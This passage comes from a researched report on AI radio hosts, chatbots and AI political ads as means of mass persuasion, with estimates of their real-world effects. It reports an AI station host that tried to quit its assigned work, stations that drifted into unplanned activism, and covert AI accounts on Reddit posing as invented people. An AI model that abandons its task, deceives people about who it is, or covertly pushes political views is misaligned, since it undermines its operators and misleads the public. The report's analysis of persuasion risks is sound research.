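An AI host could discuss an economic policy on all 56 days of an eight-week run. The social media creators whom Chmel and colleagues studied were also free to choose when to bring up politics, so their results give a rough idea of how much that freedom matters. The mostly apolitical creators shifted policy views by 0.05 or 0.15 SD, depending on the comparison group. The larger figure, from the comparison with non-political creators, is more than four times the effect of the stealth chatbot but less than half that of the overt conversation. Non-political creators are the closer match to Kalla's unmodified chatbot, because both give people similar entertainment or help without the added politics.

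Kalla's chatbot also had an advantage over a broadcaster because it could argue against each person's own view, whereas a host gives supporters and opponents the same argument. Suppose 70% of a host's listeners already favour a rent freeze, and a series of segments moves the other 30% towards it by 4 points. If the supporters do not change, the average shift across the whole audience is 1.2 points.

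Opponents are also the listeners most likely to leave. The 0.36 SD effect came from a conversation that the study required, but listeners can turn off a radio segment. A host that wants to keep its opponents listening might make its arguments shorter or less frequent, which would make it more like the stealth chatbot. If it argues at length, its remaining audience may mostly be people who agree with it.

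Kalla's experiment also cannot measure how much ordinary chatbots influence politics without anyone intending it. The unmodified chatbot could answer questions about the policy too, and any slant in its answers would have affected its users' opinions without counting towards the 0.034 SD. An AI host's unintended slant could matter more, because the host chooses the stories as well as answering questions about them.

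### Who will talk politics with an AI

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) are often cited for finding that only 73 of about 8,000 people agreed to discuss politics with an AI. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, they bought an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot. The advertisement reached 8,253 people. It led to 102 conversations in which the user wrote at least one message (1.2% of those reached) and 73 in which the user wrote at least two (0.9%).

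Many of the other 8,180 or so people may not have noticed the advertisement, since most people scroll past most advertisements. The figure is therefore better evidence of how hard it is to recruit strangers than of how they feel about political conversations with AI. But real campaigns also have to recruit strangers, and they have had similar trouble. Tadepalli cites one campaign whose chatbot got replies from 1.7% of the voters it texted.

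Paying participants helped somewhat. Chen and colleagues first spent $199.74 on an advertisement that offered no reward, and it produced 55 conversations. The $1 offer then produced 102 conversations from $96.35 of advertising. That was nearly four times as many per advertising dollar, though the rewards themselves cost another $168. The researchers did not randomly assign people to see one advertisement or the other, so the comparison is only a rough guide to the effect of payment.

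The estimate that persuading a voter costs roughly $50 to $75 with AI and $100 with traditional advertising also comes from this study. AI looks cheaper because Chen and colleagues heavily discounted the effect of advertising but applied no such discount to the chatbots. They asked 12 experts how large the effect of a video advertisement would be in real life, compared with its effect in a survey experiment. The median answer was 14%, but to be cautious the researchers used the lowest answer, 1%.

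The choice of discount changes which method is cheaper. In Chen and colleagues' first survey experiment, both the chatbot and a video of a teacher had raised support for an immigration policy by about 5 percentage points a month later. Taking 1% of that gives an effect of 0.05 points, so at $50 per 1,000 views, each persuaded person costs $0.05 ÷ 0.0005, or $100. Taking the median of 14% gives an effect of 0.7 points and a cost of about $7, which would make advertising far cheaper than the chatbots. The chatbots' real cost is also probably higher than estimated, because the researchers found signs that participants from Prolific, the survey platform they used, were more persuadable or more willing to engage than people who came through Meta.

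Better models have narrowed the gap somewhat. The chatbots in the 2025 study were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements, and the newer models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) were more persuasive. But a chatbot would have to become almost seven times as persuasive to cut its cost from $48 to $7 a voter, unless people also became much easier to recruit.

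An AI host avoids part of the recruitment problem because its listeners don't have to agree to a political conversation. It still has to attract an audience, and Simon argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them once they are paying attention.

### Four weeks with a friendly AI

Listeners who become attached to a host may put up with more politics before they stop listening. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) tested whether an AI's manner can create such attachment. They asked 2,028 British adults to talk with an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and 89% completed the study.

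The researchers identified a pattern in a language model's internal activity that corresponds to relationship-seeking behaviour, such as joking, simulating emotion and claiming to have had human experiences. Adding this pattern made the model warmer, and subtracting it made the model colder and more formal. The researchers made five versions of the model this way, from very cold to very warm. Half of the conversations were about personal and emotional topics, and half were about British policy.

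At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 0–100 scale. By the twentieth session, the difference had shrunk to 4 points. About half of the change happened because people tired of the warm versions, and the rest because they came to like the cold versions more. People never rated the warm versions as more helpful. The first month of audience figures for an AI host that relies on charm might therefore be misleading.

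Attachment did not fade in the same way. The warm versions increased participants' sadness at the end of conversations by 6.0 points and their feeling of being understood by 10.3 points. Over the four weeks, this sadness rose, especially in the final week, when participants were about to lose access to the AI, while the feeling of being understood fell. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a split between liking and wanting, in which people keep seeking out something they enjoy less. They found no clear benefit to participants' social or psychological health.

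Moderately warm versions of the AI were the most likeable and created the most attachment, while the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues rated 100 ordinary AI models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that models became steadily more relationship-seeking over that period. The typical 2025 model was a little over a quarter of the way from the neutral version to the warmest one.

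The most relevant measure for persuasion is reliance, which covered wanting to discuss problems with the AI, acting on its advice and using information it had given. Warmth raised reliance by only 2.7 points. The topic of conversation mattered more. People who talked about personal and emotional matters scored 8.6 points higher than people who talked about policy, and this gap grew over the month. Callers could therefore come to rely more on an AI host that discusses break-ups than on one that debates taxes, but they would not have to accept its opinions on tax to trust its advice about a break-up.

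The trial did find that participants saw the warm versions as relatively more like a friend than a tool, and that four weeks of use shifted their beliefs about whether AI in general is conscious. Talking to an AI that jokes and describes feelings gives people a direct, if misleading, reason to change their minds about AI consciousness but not about subjects like immigration, so these results are weak evidence about other beliefs.

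Nearly all of these comparisons are between versions of an AI, so they do not show the effect of chatting with one every day. Measuring that effect requires a control group that does a different daily activity. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) used this design, assigning people to either chat with the companion chatbot Replika or play word games for three weeks.

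People probably need a reply to feel understood, so an AI host's broadcasts might create less attachment than the chatbots did in Kirk and colleagues' trial. But listening takes less effort than typing, and people can do it for far longer.

### Heavy users

Participants in the trial spent at most 3 hours and 20 minutes with the AI over 20 sessions. Someone who has an AI host on for an hour a day would pass that total on the fourth day. The trial therefore tested fairly light use, and most of the evidence about heavy use comes from surveys.

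Few people appear to use AI heavily for companionship or support. Before the trial, 33% of Kirk and colleagues' participants said they had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily. People who used AI heavily for any purpose were 11 times as likely to have used it in these ways.

People who use companion chatbots more also tend to be more attached to them, though, as with talk radio, the attachment may have come first. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites a survey by Liu and colleagues in which attachment was associated with greater wellbeing but a less clear sense of self. The same review describes research finding that Replika users could become attached to the chatbot when they were distressed and isolated and it gave them emotional support.

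*The User-In-Context Framework* also describes a four-week experiment by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI that varied whether a chatbot used text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and what kind of conversation people had with it. Both affected emotional dependence and problematic use. People who trusted the chatbot at the start and felt socially drawn to it also became more dependent. An AI host's most devoted listeners would probably not be a random sample of its audience either, so the average effect across the audience could badly misstate the host's influence on them.

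Listeners' devotion to an AI host could also make its influence fragile. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of conversations with companion chatbots, quotes a user who told a chatbot, "It feels like you're no longer as invested in our relationship." Users were distressed when a chatbot they had confided in did not respond as they expected. An operator who moves an AI host to a new model, or suddenly has it campaign for a party, could upset the listeners who trust it most.

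## AI hosts, AI influencers and AI campaigns so far

AI hosts are already on air, and political campaigns have spent heavily on AI, but hardly anyone has measured how either affected people's beliefs. There is more evidence about what an AI host broadcasts when nobody directs it and how many people choose to listen.

### Four stations that ran themselves

In December 2025 Andon Labs put four internet radio stations on air, each run by a different AI model. Radio Online's *AI-Run Radio Experiment Reveals Distinct Personalities* lists them as OpenAIR (GPT-5.5), Thinking Frequencies (Claude Opus 4.7), Backlink Broadcast (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and Grok and Roll Radio (Grok 4.3). Each model got $20 and the same instruction to develop a personality and make a profit. The models could search the web, track their stations' finances and deal with listeners, according to Android Authority.

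They made little money. The project's only sponsorship brought in $45, which doesn't suggest a large audience, although a model could also have a large audience and be bad at selling airtime.

The stations soon developed very different personalities, which Radio Online describes as ranging from calm and polished to repetitive, conspiracy-focused and politically activist. Gemini began repeatedly pairing tragedies with pop songs, and Claude tried to quit, citing concerns about burnout.

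The activism was unplanned, so an owner can't assume that a host without political instructions will stay neutral. A plausible cause is feedback, since a host that runs for months probably works partly from a record of its own broadcasts. If it covers a protest and then treats protests as part of its personality, it will cover more of them. An instruction to develop a personality encourages this.

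The experiment ran only one station per model, so it can't separate a model's leanings from chance. Running ten copies of each station would help show whether hosts that share a model drift in the same direction or in different directions that partly cancel out nationally.

Commercial stations will probably control their AI hosts more tightly. In the Reuters Institute's *Is it possible to build a local radio station powered by AI?*, the head of a company that sells AI presenters says its software scans Facebook, Twitter, Instagram and 250,000 news sources for topics trending in a local market. The software then feeds those topics to an AI DJ or newsreader, which the company can connect directly to a station's automation system. A host that is given its topics this way has less opportunity to turn to activism.

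### A day without presenters

The Swiss public station Couleur 3 tried a much more controlled version in April 2023, when it gave its daytime schedule to AI for one day. It used cloned voices of its own presenters and told its audience what it was doing. Many of the listeners who got in touch wanted the humans back.

People who write to a station are often its most loyal listeners, and these listeners had just lost the presenters they knew. Their reaction reflected attachment to those presenters as well as dislike of AI. One day is also too short for anyone to get used to a replacement.

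Thy, the AI presenter on the Australian station CADA, had a very different reception. CADA broadcast the show for months without telling listeners that Thy was artificial, so they had no reason to ask for a human presenter. The show reached about 72,000 people before a journalist's questions made the news in 2025. It was a music show, and Thy's few words between songs gave listeners little to judge. Neither case included a survey of what listeners believed before and after.

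### Who has the largest audiences

Neuro-sama is probably the most successful AI host so far. At the start of 2026 its Twitch channel had about 160,000 paid subscriptions, more than any other channel. Its viewers chose to watch, and many paid, unlike the participants in most persuasion experiments. But Neuro-sama gets a good deal of human help from its creator, a programmer known as Vedal, who adjusts the system and often appears on the stream. Ye and colleagues studied how fans bond with Neuro-sama, but did not test whether watching changes their opinions.

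The most followed virtual influencers depend on people even more. Lu, the animated face of the Brazilian retailer Magazine Luiza, has more than 7 million Instagram followers, but the company's marketing staff direct the character. Its following shows that many people will accept an artificial figure, but it doesn't show that an AI could have built that following by itself.

So far, the AI personalities with the biggest audiences have had the most human direction, while Andon's stations had almost no human direction and struggled to sell a sponsorship. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the stations, which had months to build a following, while Lu and Neuro-sama have had years. It still counts against the idea that someone can simply launch an AI host and expect a large audience.

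### Ghost creators

In September 2026 Semafor reported on "ghost creators", paid actors who read AI-written scripts. They are close to being AI hosts, but with a real person speaking the AI's words. Couleur 3 instead used cloned human voices.

Virtual influencers tend to be somewhat less persuasive than human ones, but ghost creators could avoid this handicap because their followers see a human and can become attached to that person in the usual way. A rule requiring labels on artificial images or voices might not cover their videos, since the footage is real. They also make AI hosts harder to count, because nothing on the screen distinguishes ghost creators from people who write their own material.

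If a company picks the subjects and approves the scripts, AI has only cut its costs. But a model that picks its own subjects could drift as Andon's stations did, and an actor paid to voice its scripts might have little reason to object while the payments kept coming.

### Plenty of supply, little attention

AI-generated music makes up a much larger share of uploads than of streams. The streaming service Deezer reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (October 2026) that it receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on peak days. These tracks account for only 1–3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of their streams were fraudulent, which usually means that software played them to collect royalties. If that share still held, people listening to AI tracks would account for as little as 0.15% to 0.45% of Deezer's streams.

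Deezer partly causes the gap by labeling AI tracks and keeping them out of its recommendations. All new music also competes with decades of familiar songs. The figures could be quite different on a platform that recommended AI tracks, so they are better evidence about AI content that platforms don't recommend than about AI content in general.

Podcasts seem to follow the same pattern. Inception Point AI told The Hollywood Reporter in September 2025 that it was making more than 3,000 episodes a week for $1 or less each, and that its network had reached 10 million downloads in two years. That is about 96,000 downloads a week, or 32 for every episode at the 2025 rate of production. The true average was higher, since the company presumably made fewer episodes at first, but most of these shows must have tiny audiences. At $1 an episode, the company can keep an AI host on air for years in case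 its audience grows, even with so few listeners that a human presenter would normally give up.

### AI advertisements in the 2026 midterms

The 2026 American midterm elections were the largest political trial of AI content to date. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024 (Deck, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, 2026). Republican-affiliated groups produced 90% of the ads. Total ad spending had passed $7 billion by late October (Wesleyan Media Project, *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races*, 2026), so AI-generated ads accounted for less than 3% of it.

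Rogelberg (2026) describes a study in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* that found no disclaimer on more than 70% of AI campaign videos. In *Scripps News poll*, Rafferty (2026) reports a poll in which 43% of voters said AI ads had fooled them during the campaign. The true share could be higher or lower, because people who are still fooled can't report it and others may blame AI for a misleading ad that humans made. Being fooled also doesn't always mean being persuaded, since a voter can mistake a fake clip for a real one and still vote the same way.

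Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) quotes the philosopher Cailin O'Connor, who thinks an ad's emotional effect can persist even when viewers recognise the ad as synthetic. The legal scholar Nate Persily worries less about people being duped than about politicians who dismiss genuine recordings as deepfakes. If Persily is right, AI could change beliefs by making people doubt true reports, and counting successful AI ads would miss this effect.

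The best-known test was the Senate race in Texas, where AI-generated attack ads portrayed the Democrat, James Talarico, as a radical who defaced Bibles. PolitiFact reports that one group's AI ads had gained about 1.4 million impressions on Facebook by late June. An impression only means that an ad appeared on a screen, and the same person may account for many. Talarico responded with an ad in which he walked among television sets playing the attacks. Another of his ads carried the line "Made by humans, not AI", according to *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026).

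After Talarico won, Republican strategists said that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in ads (Javaid, 2026, *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*). Javaid's companion broadcast, *Postmortem of AI ads*, reports that data gathered during this campaign will help to aim future ads at very specific audiences. Such targeting may add less than the industry hopes, since personalising the argument made AI less than a point more persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

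Some AI ads may never have been meant for undecided voters. Based on Spencer Pratt's campaign for mayor of Los Angeles, FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* speculates that such ads mainly spread among online influencers who already support the candidate. They could bring in donations and followers without winning votes in the city. That would fit the petition experiments, in which AI got signatures mainly from people who already agreed with the cause.

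### Chatbots that text voters

AI ads are a poor test of whether the findings from experiments on conversation hold outside the laboratory, because they are short videos that cannot reply to viewers. A few campaigns tried AI agents that discuss politics by text message, which is much closer to what the experiments studied.

Convos builds a chatbot from a candidate's website, past remarks and favourite talking points, then sends mass texts to start conversations. Its co-founder Tom Carroll told Deseret News (2026) that voters can text the number again at any time during the campaign. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes agents that can hold thousands of conversations a day. They record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used the agents despite being "personally pretty against AI".

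Few voters answered. This table sets out the figures that campaigns and vendors have released.

| Campaign or vendor | Texts or voters | Replies or conversations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Our Courts, Wisconsin court race | Over 1.1 million voters | Over 10,000 replies | About 0.9% |
| Vector Political, several campaigns | 2.5 million texts | 20,000–30,000 conversations | 0.8–1.2% |
| One campaign in the midterms | Not stated | Not stated | 1.7% |

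The Wisconsin figures come from Wisconsin Public Radio, Vector Political's figures come from NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, and the 1.7% comes from Tadepalli. Vector Political's Marty Santalucia also told NPR that 5–10% of people respond to texts. That rate would produce 125,000 to 250,000 responses from 2.5 million texts, far more than the number of conversations. Sending several texts to the same person would explain part of the gap, as would replies such as "stop" that never became conversations.

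The low response is almost no evidence of how well the AI argues, because a human almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over only when someone replies. About 98% of the people in these campaigns ignored the text, as people usually do, and never exchanged a word with the AI. Even ordinary political texts raise turnout only slightly, according to Northeastern University's *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds*. Jessica Alter, whose organisation Tech for Campaigns helps Democrats with digital marketing, doubts that AI can rescue a channel that people already hate.

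In the campaign with the 1.7% response rate, 10–20% of those who replied kept texting for an hour or more, which is roughly 2 to 3 in every 1,000 voters targeted. An hour is several times longer than the conversations that changed opinions in the experiments. But anyone who texts a campaign for that long is unusually interested in politics, and may be a firm supporter or someone who enjoys provoking a bot.

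### Tadepalli's argument

In November 2026, two weeks after the midterms, Tadepalli argues that the persuasive power AI shows in experiments has not appeared in the real world. Tadepalli draws on the same studies as people who fear AI persuasion, and reasons that because AI beats champion debaters and any campaign or intelligence agency can use it, the results should be visible by now. Tadepalli looks for them in the midterms, foreign influence operations and social media, and finds none.

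In the midterms, people responded weakly to chatbots, and the campaigns themselves admitted that AI ads were not very effective. The polls also suggest that AI messages had little effect. If the messages had changed minds late in the campaign, the party that used them most should have done better than the polls predicted. Republicans paid for most of the AI ads, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

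Tadepalli attributes the gap partly to people in experiments paying attention, holding weak opinions and trusting the AI by default. A real canvasser has to keep people from shutting the door. Linch, who also doubts that AI's advantage carries over, thinks AI's persuasive abilities are much less well understood than its abilities in mathematics or cybersecurity. Linch also counts capturing attention and building relationships as forms of persuasion. By that broader definition, failing to get a reply is a failure to persuade, and future AI might become better at getting replies.

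The argument about conditions is convincing for texts and advertisements, which interrupt people, but it applies less to a host like Neuro-sama, whose viewers choose to watch.

### Why election results can't isolate the effect

The polling argument is the weakest part of the case. To measure the effect of AI ads, researchers would need to know how Republicans would have done without them, and a single national election can't show that. Suppose the ads gave Republicans an extra 0.3 points. Without them, Democrats would have beaten the polls by 4.3 points instead of 4, and nobody could have told the difference. An effect of that size is plausible for ads that made up less than 3% of spending.

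If an ad changed minds in August, October's polls would already reflect the change, so the ad would not have caused a polling error. Polls also go wrong for reasons unrelated to persuasion, such as when one party's supporters are less willing to answer or when pollsters misjudge who will vote.

Comparing spending with results doesn't work either, because campaigns move their money in response to the polls. The Wesleyan Media Project found that 93% of ad spending in Georgia's Senate race in the second half of October was pro-Democratic, after pro-Republican spending had dropped considerably. Anyone who compared spending with votes there might credit the ads with a lead that Republicans had already conceded. In Texas, by contrast, only a third of late October spending favoured the Democrats, and Talarico still won. If that result is evidence that AI ads don't work, it is nearly as strong evidence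 against the human-made ads that ran beside them.

Talarico made the AI ads a campaign issue, so the Texas result combines whatever the ads did to his support with whatever he gained by attacking them. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Axios that distrust of AI is the one thing left and right seem to agree on. An AI ad could therefore persuade some viewers and turn others against its sponsor. A party's national result can't show how well AI worked either, because supporters of both parties used it. The Wisconsin chatbot supported Chris Taylor, a liberal judge, and Parsi is a Democrat.

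The midterms make it unlikely that Republican AI ads produced a late swing of several points, unless something equally large cancelled it out. The ads could still have had an effect of a few tenths of a point, which would be enough to decide a close race. To detect an effect that small, a campaign would have to send AI messages to randomly chosen voters and compare those voters with the rest. Campaigns that ran such tests might not publish the results, since vendors told NPR that their clients don't want to publicise even their use of AI.

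### Covert campaigns

The record of covert AI persuasion looks even weaker. OpenAI's first report on influence operations that used its models described five, linked to countries including Russia, China and Iran. Investigators rate such operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1, for posts that stay within one community on one platform, to 6, for operations that provoke a policy response or a call to violence. None of the five scored above 2. Tadepalli notes that many operations used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

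That report dates from 2024, and AI has become considerably more persuasive since then. Tadepalli cites a more recent example, in which the Midas Project, a watchdog group, found hundreds of fake accounts arguing against American controls on chip exports to China. Tadepalli doubts that the accounts changed anyone's mind, but this is a guess, as nobody appears to have asked the people who read the posts.

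Investigators also see a biased sample. Accounts that repeat themselves, post at odd hours or reply to one another are the easiest to catch, and such accounts tend to be unpersuasive. OpenAI can examine how people use its own services, but not how an intelligence agency uses models on its own computers. The Breakout Scale measures how far a message spreads rather than whether it changes beliefs, so an operation that persuaded forty legislative aides in a private group could get the lowest score.

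At least one covert effort seems to have persuaded people. From late 2024 to early 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly credit anyone who changes it. The accounts made more than 1,700 comments, some in the voices of invented people such as a trauma counsellor. In an unpublished draft, the researchers reported that the accounts earned credit three to six times as often as human commenters. The forum's members learned about the experiment only after the researchers told the moderators.

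This is a limited exception to Tadepalli's claim. The forum's members had asked strangers to argue with them, which removed most of the difficulty of getting their attention. They also gave credit soon after reading a comment, and nobody checked whether their new opinions lasted.

Large operations are less likely to succeed undetected, because more people have a chance to notice them and a channel with millions of followers attracts journalists. An operator who wanted a mass audience might therefore do better with an openly artificial host and a secret sponsor. Listeners would know that the host was an AI and could check its facts, but they would not know who had chosen its subjects.

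## What the estimates imply for influence at scale

Nobody has measured how much an AI host changes opinion across a whole country, but the experiments allow a rough calculation. That calculation helps separate fears that depend on persuasive skill from fears that depend on already having an audience.

### Reach times lasting shift

The simplest model multiplies how many people a host reaches by how much it changes them:

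Population effect = share of the population reached × lasting shift per listener

In a hypothetical example, a country has 150 million voters. A very persuasive host reaches 1% of them, or 1.5 million people, and permanently changes the minds of 3% of those listeners, or 45,000 people. A much duller service reaches half of all voters and changes the minds of only 1% of its audience, or 750,000 people. The host is three times as persuasive as the service but has about a seventeenth of the effect. To match the service, the host would have to convert half of its listeners.

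Chen and colleagues build their framework on the same two steps, which they take from the political scientist John Zaller. A voter has to receive a message before accepting or rejecting it. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure only the second step, because the researchers pay participants to receive the message.

The model's shift per listener should also be the difference between the effect of hearing the AI host and the effect of whatever that person would have heard otherwise. If a station replaces a conservative presenter with an equally conservative and equally persuasive AI, the AI may influence thousands of listeners without changing national opinion at all. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers need to find out how often AI persuasion displaces other persuasion before they can estimate effects on society from effects per conversation.

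### Hearing the same host every week

A regular host reaches the same people again and again. Suppose each week's programmes move a listener by e points, and a fraction ρ (the Greek letter rho) of the existing shift survives to the next week. Over many weeks the total approaches:

e + eρ + eρ² + … = e/(1 − ρ)

If e is 1 point and half of the shift remains after each week (ρ = 0.5), the total levels off at 2 points. If nine-tenths remains (ρ = 0.9), the total levels off at 10 points but takes 22 weeks to reach 9.

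How quickly changes in opinion fade can therefore matter more than how persuasive each programme is, and the evidence on fading varies widely. This table converts four earlier results into weekly rates of fading.

| Study | What people saw | ρ | Eventual total if e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baum and colleagues | Fox News clip | 0.15 | 1.2 points |
| Baum and colleagues | MSNBC clip | 0.47 | 1.9 points |
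| The 2025 British experiments | GPT-4o conversation | About 0.8 | About 5 points |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | AI conversation | 0.92–0.96 | 12–23 points |

The clips' rates come from a follow-up after one week, GPT-4o's from one after a month, and the last from one after 5 to 10 months. The last two rows assume that changes in opinion fade at a constant rate. They probably fade quickly at first and then slowly, so the highest values of ρ describe the part of the effect that remains after the first few weeks.

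If the bottom row applied to AI hosts, even a mildly persuasive one could move its regular listeners by more than 10 points within a year or so. The longer experiments have found much smaller effects. Social media creators moved their followers' policy views by 1.7 to 3.4 points in about ten weeks, on the more favourable of two comparisons. With ρ at 0.8, that implies 0.4 to 0.8 points a week and an eventual total of about 2 to 4 points. Some of that shift should have lasted until January, but the January estimates were close to zero. Eight weeks of stealth persuasion by a chatbot moved views even less than the creators did.

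The formula gives totals that are too high partly because it ignores saturation. It assumes that the fiftieth programme adds as much as the first, but by then listeners have usually heard the best arguments, and those who have come to agree with the host have less far to move. Suppose a listener starts 40 points from the host's position and each week closes 2.5% of the remaining gap. The first week still adds 1 point, but with ρ at 0.9 the total levels off at about 8 points instead of 10. The total will be lower still if the arguments also become stale.

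Opposing messages reduce the total further. If a rival programme pushes the same listener back by 0.6 points a week, the host's net weekly gain is 0.4 points, and the total falls from 10 points to 4. For some listeners, e may even be negative. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health describes a study in which 845 people repeatedly saw messages about climate change. With repetition, people biased against scientific authority found the messages more tiring and harder to understand, and became less likely to support measures against climate change. Support for these measures became more likely among people biased in favour of scientific authority. A host that repeats itself could therefore divide its audience without changing the average much.

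A lasting shift of 1 to 4 points among regular listeners seems a reasonable working range for an AI host that argues often. This range is an inference from evidence on human creators and short AI conversations, and the true figure could be close to zero.

### Audiences vary more than persuaders do

*For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that researchers have concentrated on how persuasive messages are when the number of people who see them matters more. A popular video can easily reach a hundred times as many people as a typical one, but hardly any message is a hundred times as persuasive as average. An ordinary message that reaches a huge audience will therefore usually have more effect than a very persuasive one that few people see.

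In the experiment that compared AI with human experts, the unrestricted AI moved opinion about three times as far as untrained survey-takers did, the widest gap between any two groups. Individuals within the same human group typically differed by less than a point.

Leading AI models differ even less in persuasiveness. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* had four models argue that illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower college fees. The most persuasive, Claude Sonnet 4, raised support by 22.4 percentage points, and the least persuasive, Grok 4, raised it by 18.8. Switching from the worst model to the best would therefore increase an operator's effect by about a fifth. By contrast, Father Coughlin's weekly audience was hundreds of thousands of times larger than the few dozen people who download a typical mass-produced AI podcast.

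The two terms aren't fully independent, because being good at influencing people can also attract an audience. But a host that argues for longer may persuade each listener more while losing those who only came for the music. Counting people reached also gives the same weight to someone who glanced at a clip and someone who listens for an hour every day, which is a serious weakness when estimating the influence of a regular host.

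### What it costs to persuade a voter

Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with chatbots and $100 with advertising. These estimates depend on the price of advertising space and on how heavily the researchers discount the effect of advertisements. The $100 figure uses $50 per thousand views, which campaign professionals gave as a typical price in 2024. In Google's own data, the price was $2.70 to $8.10. At those prices, persuading a voter with advertising costs about $5 to $16, even if advertisements have only 1% of the effect they have in experiments.

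The study's estimates of how many people each method could reach are more useful. A campaign that recruited every American on the survey platform Prolific, about 110,000 people, would gain about 5,500 votes. Showing half of all American adults an advertisement for a chatbot would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. A month of YouTube advertising would reach 42 million people and gain 21,000 votes, assuming a discount factor of 1%. With the median expert's factor of 14%, it would gain nearly 300,000.

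An AI host's costs are different because making a programme costs the same however many people listen. Suppose a daily show costs $1 an episode, or $365 a year, and changes the minds of 1% of its regular listeners. Each changed mind would cost more than $1,100 with 32 listeners, but $3.65 with 10,000. This calculation leaves out the cost of attracting those 10,000 listeners, which is the larger expense.

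Simon describes winning attention as the bottleneck. Simon calls persuasiveness the "easy" part by comparison, and thinks that changing an established view is harder still. In Simon's account, these obstacles also limit good uses of AI persuasion, such as helping people quit smoking. Hackenburg and colleagues add that many platforms require users to prove who they are, and that these checks will probably become stricter as AI improves.

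Chatbot campaigns are a poor guide to what a popular AI host could do, because the host already has people's attention. But it has only its own audience's attention, and only while they enjoy the programme.

### One exceptional host or thousands of ordinary ones

An AI host charming and clever enough to move its listeners by 5 points, slightly more than the working range of 1 to 4, would need to reach a fifth of the population to move the country by 1 point. Coughlin had an audience of roughly that size, at a time when listeners had few stations to choose from. Neuro-sama has about 160,000 paid subscriptions. If all of them belonged to American voters and 5% of those voters changed their minds, that would be 8,000 people.

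A single brilliant host is therefore a weak threat to national opinion, but a stronger one in a small town or in an online community where most people follow the same few channels.

A flood of AI hosts has the opposite weakness. Anyone can launch thousands of them, but listeners have limited time. Deezer, for example, has a huge supply of AI music that is rarely played. Ten thousand new hosts with 32 listeners each would reach at most 320,000 people, or about 0.2% of the imaginary country's voters. If the hosts changed the minds of 3% of their listeners, they would persuade at most 9,600 people, and hosts on opposite sides would partly cancel each other out.

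A flood of AI programmes would matter more if a platform recommended them over human ones, perhaps because they were cheaper. The platform would then supply the audience and choose which hosts reached it, so it would hold most of the power.

### Coordinated personas

An operator could also run many AI personas that appear unconnected and have them all raise one subject on the same day, which is how the groups of small American outlets increased Twitter discussion of a policy area by a fifth. The network could also make a fringe opinion look common, because someone who hears the same complaint from a sports podcast, a cookery channel and a late-night music host may reasonably treat it as three pieces of evidence.

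Few technical barriers would stop this, because leading models readily argue for political positions. In the first experiment of *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks*, the chatbots carried out the persuasion task in every conversation. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that in August 2025 four leading models almost always tried to persuade people on controversial and conspiratorial topics when asked, but did so less often on plainly harmful ones. Later GPT and Claude models became more cautious, while Gemini became less so. A network that argued about rents or school meals would probably meet no refusals.

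The network would still have difficulty finding an audience. Most covert AI operations that investigators have caught drew engagement mainly from their own accounts, although successful ones may have gone undetected. An experiment with several artificial persuaders also found that more voices on the same side can put people off. Coordination is therefore more likely to draw attention to a subject than to change what people think about it, and the network would need personas with real followings to do either.

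### Owners and AI suppliers with a mass audience

An owner who already has a mass audience doesn't face the attention problem. The service in the opening example was not especially persuasive, but it changed 750,000 minds with a 1% shift. In the X experiment, switching to the algorithmic feed moved users' political priorities by 4.7 points. If half of a country's voters shifted by that much, national priorities would move by more than 2 points. That is a large extrapolation from about 1,200 people, but even a quarter of the effect would exceed anything a single new host could plausibly achieve.

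Hackenburg and colleagues describe two ways in which persuasive AI could concentrate influence. It could favour whoever can afford to use the best systems on a large scale, such as corporations, governments and rich campaigns. Where both sides have equal access, it could instead favour the companies that supply the AI, since they decide which positions their models will argue for. A supplier could tilt a contest this way without running any programme of its own.

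Suppose a thousand AI hosts all run on the same model and each reaches a different 0.03% of voters, so that together they reach 30%. If the model's slant moves their listeners by 1 point, national opinion moves by 0.3 points, yet no single host would look influential to a regulator. The companies that supply such models also run general-purpose chatbots, which hundreds of millions of people use every week, sometimes to ask about politics.

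Scrutiny and competition limit this power. A company with hundreds of millions of users attracts journalists, rivals and researchers who test its models for bias, and an employee may reveal a secret instruction. Rival suppliers may lean in other directions. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that cheap persuasion could help small charities and grassroots campaigns compete with richer opponents. Even so, the threat to national opinion with the best evidence behind it is an owner or supplier that already has a mass audience, because it requires only the small effects that researchers have found.

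### Slow control of topics and facts

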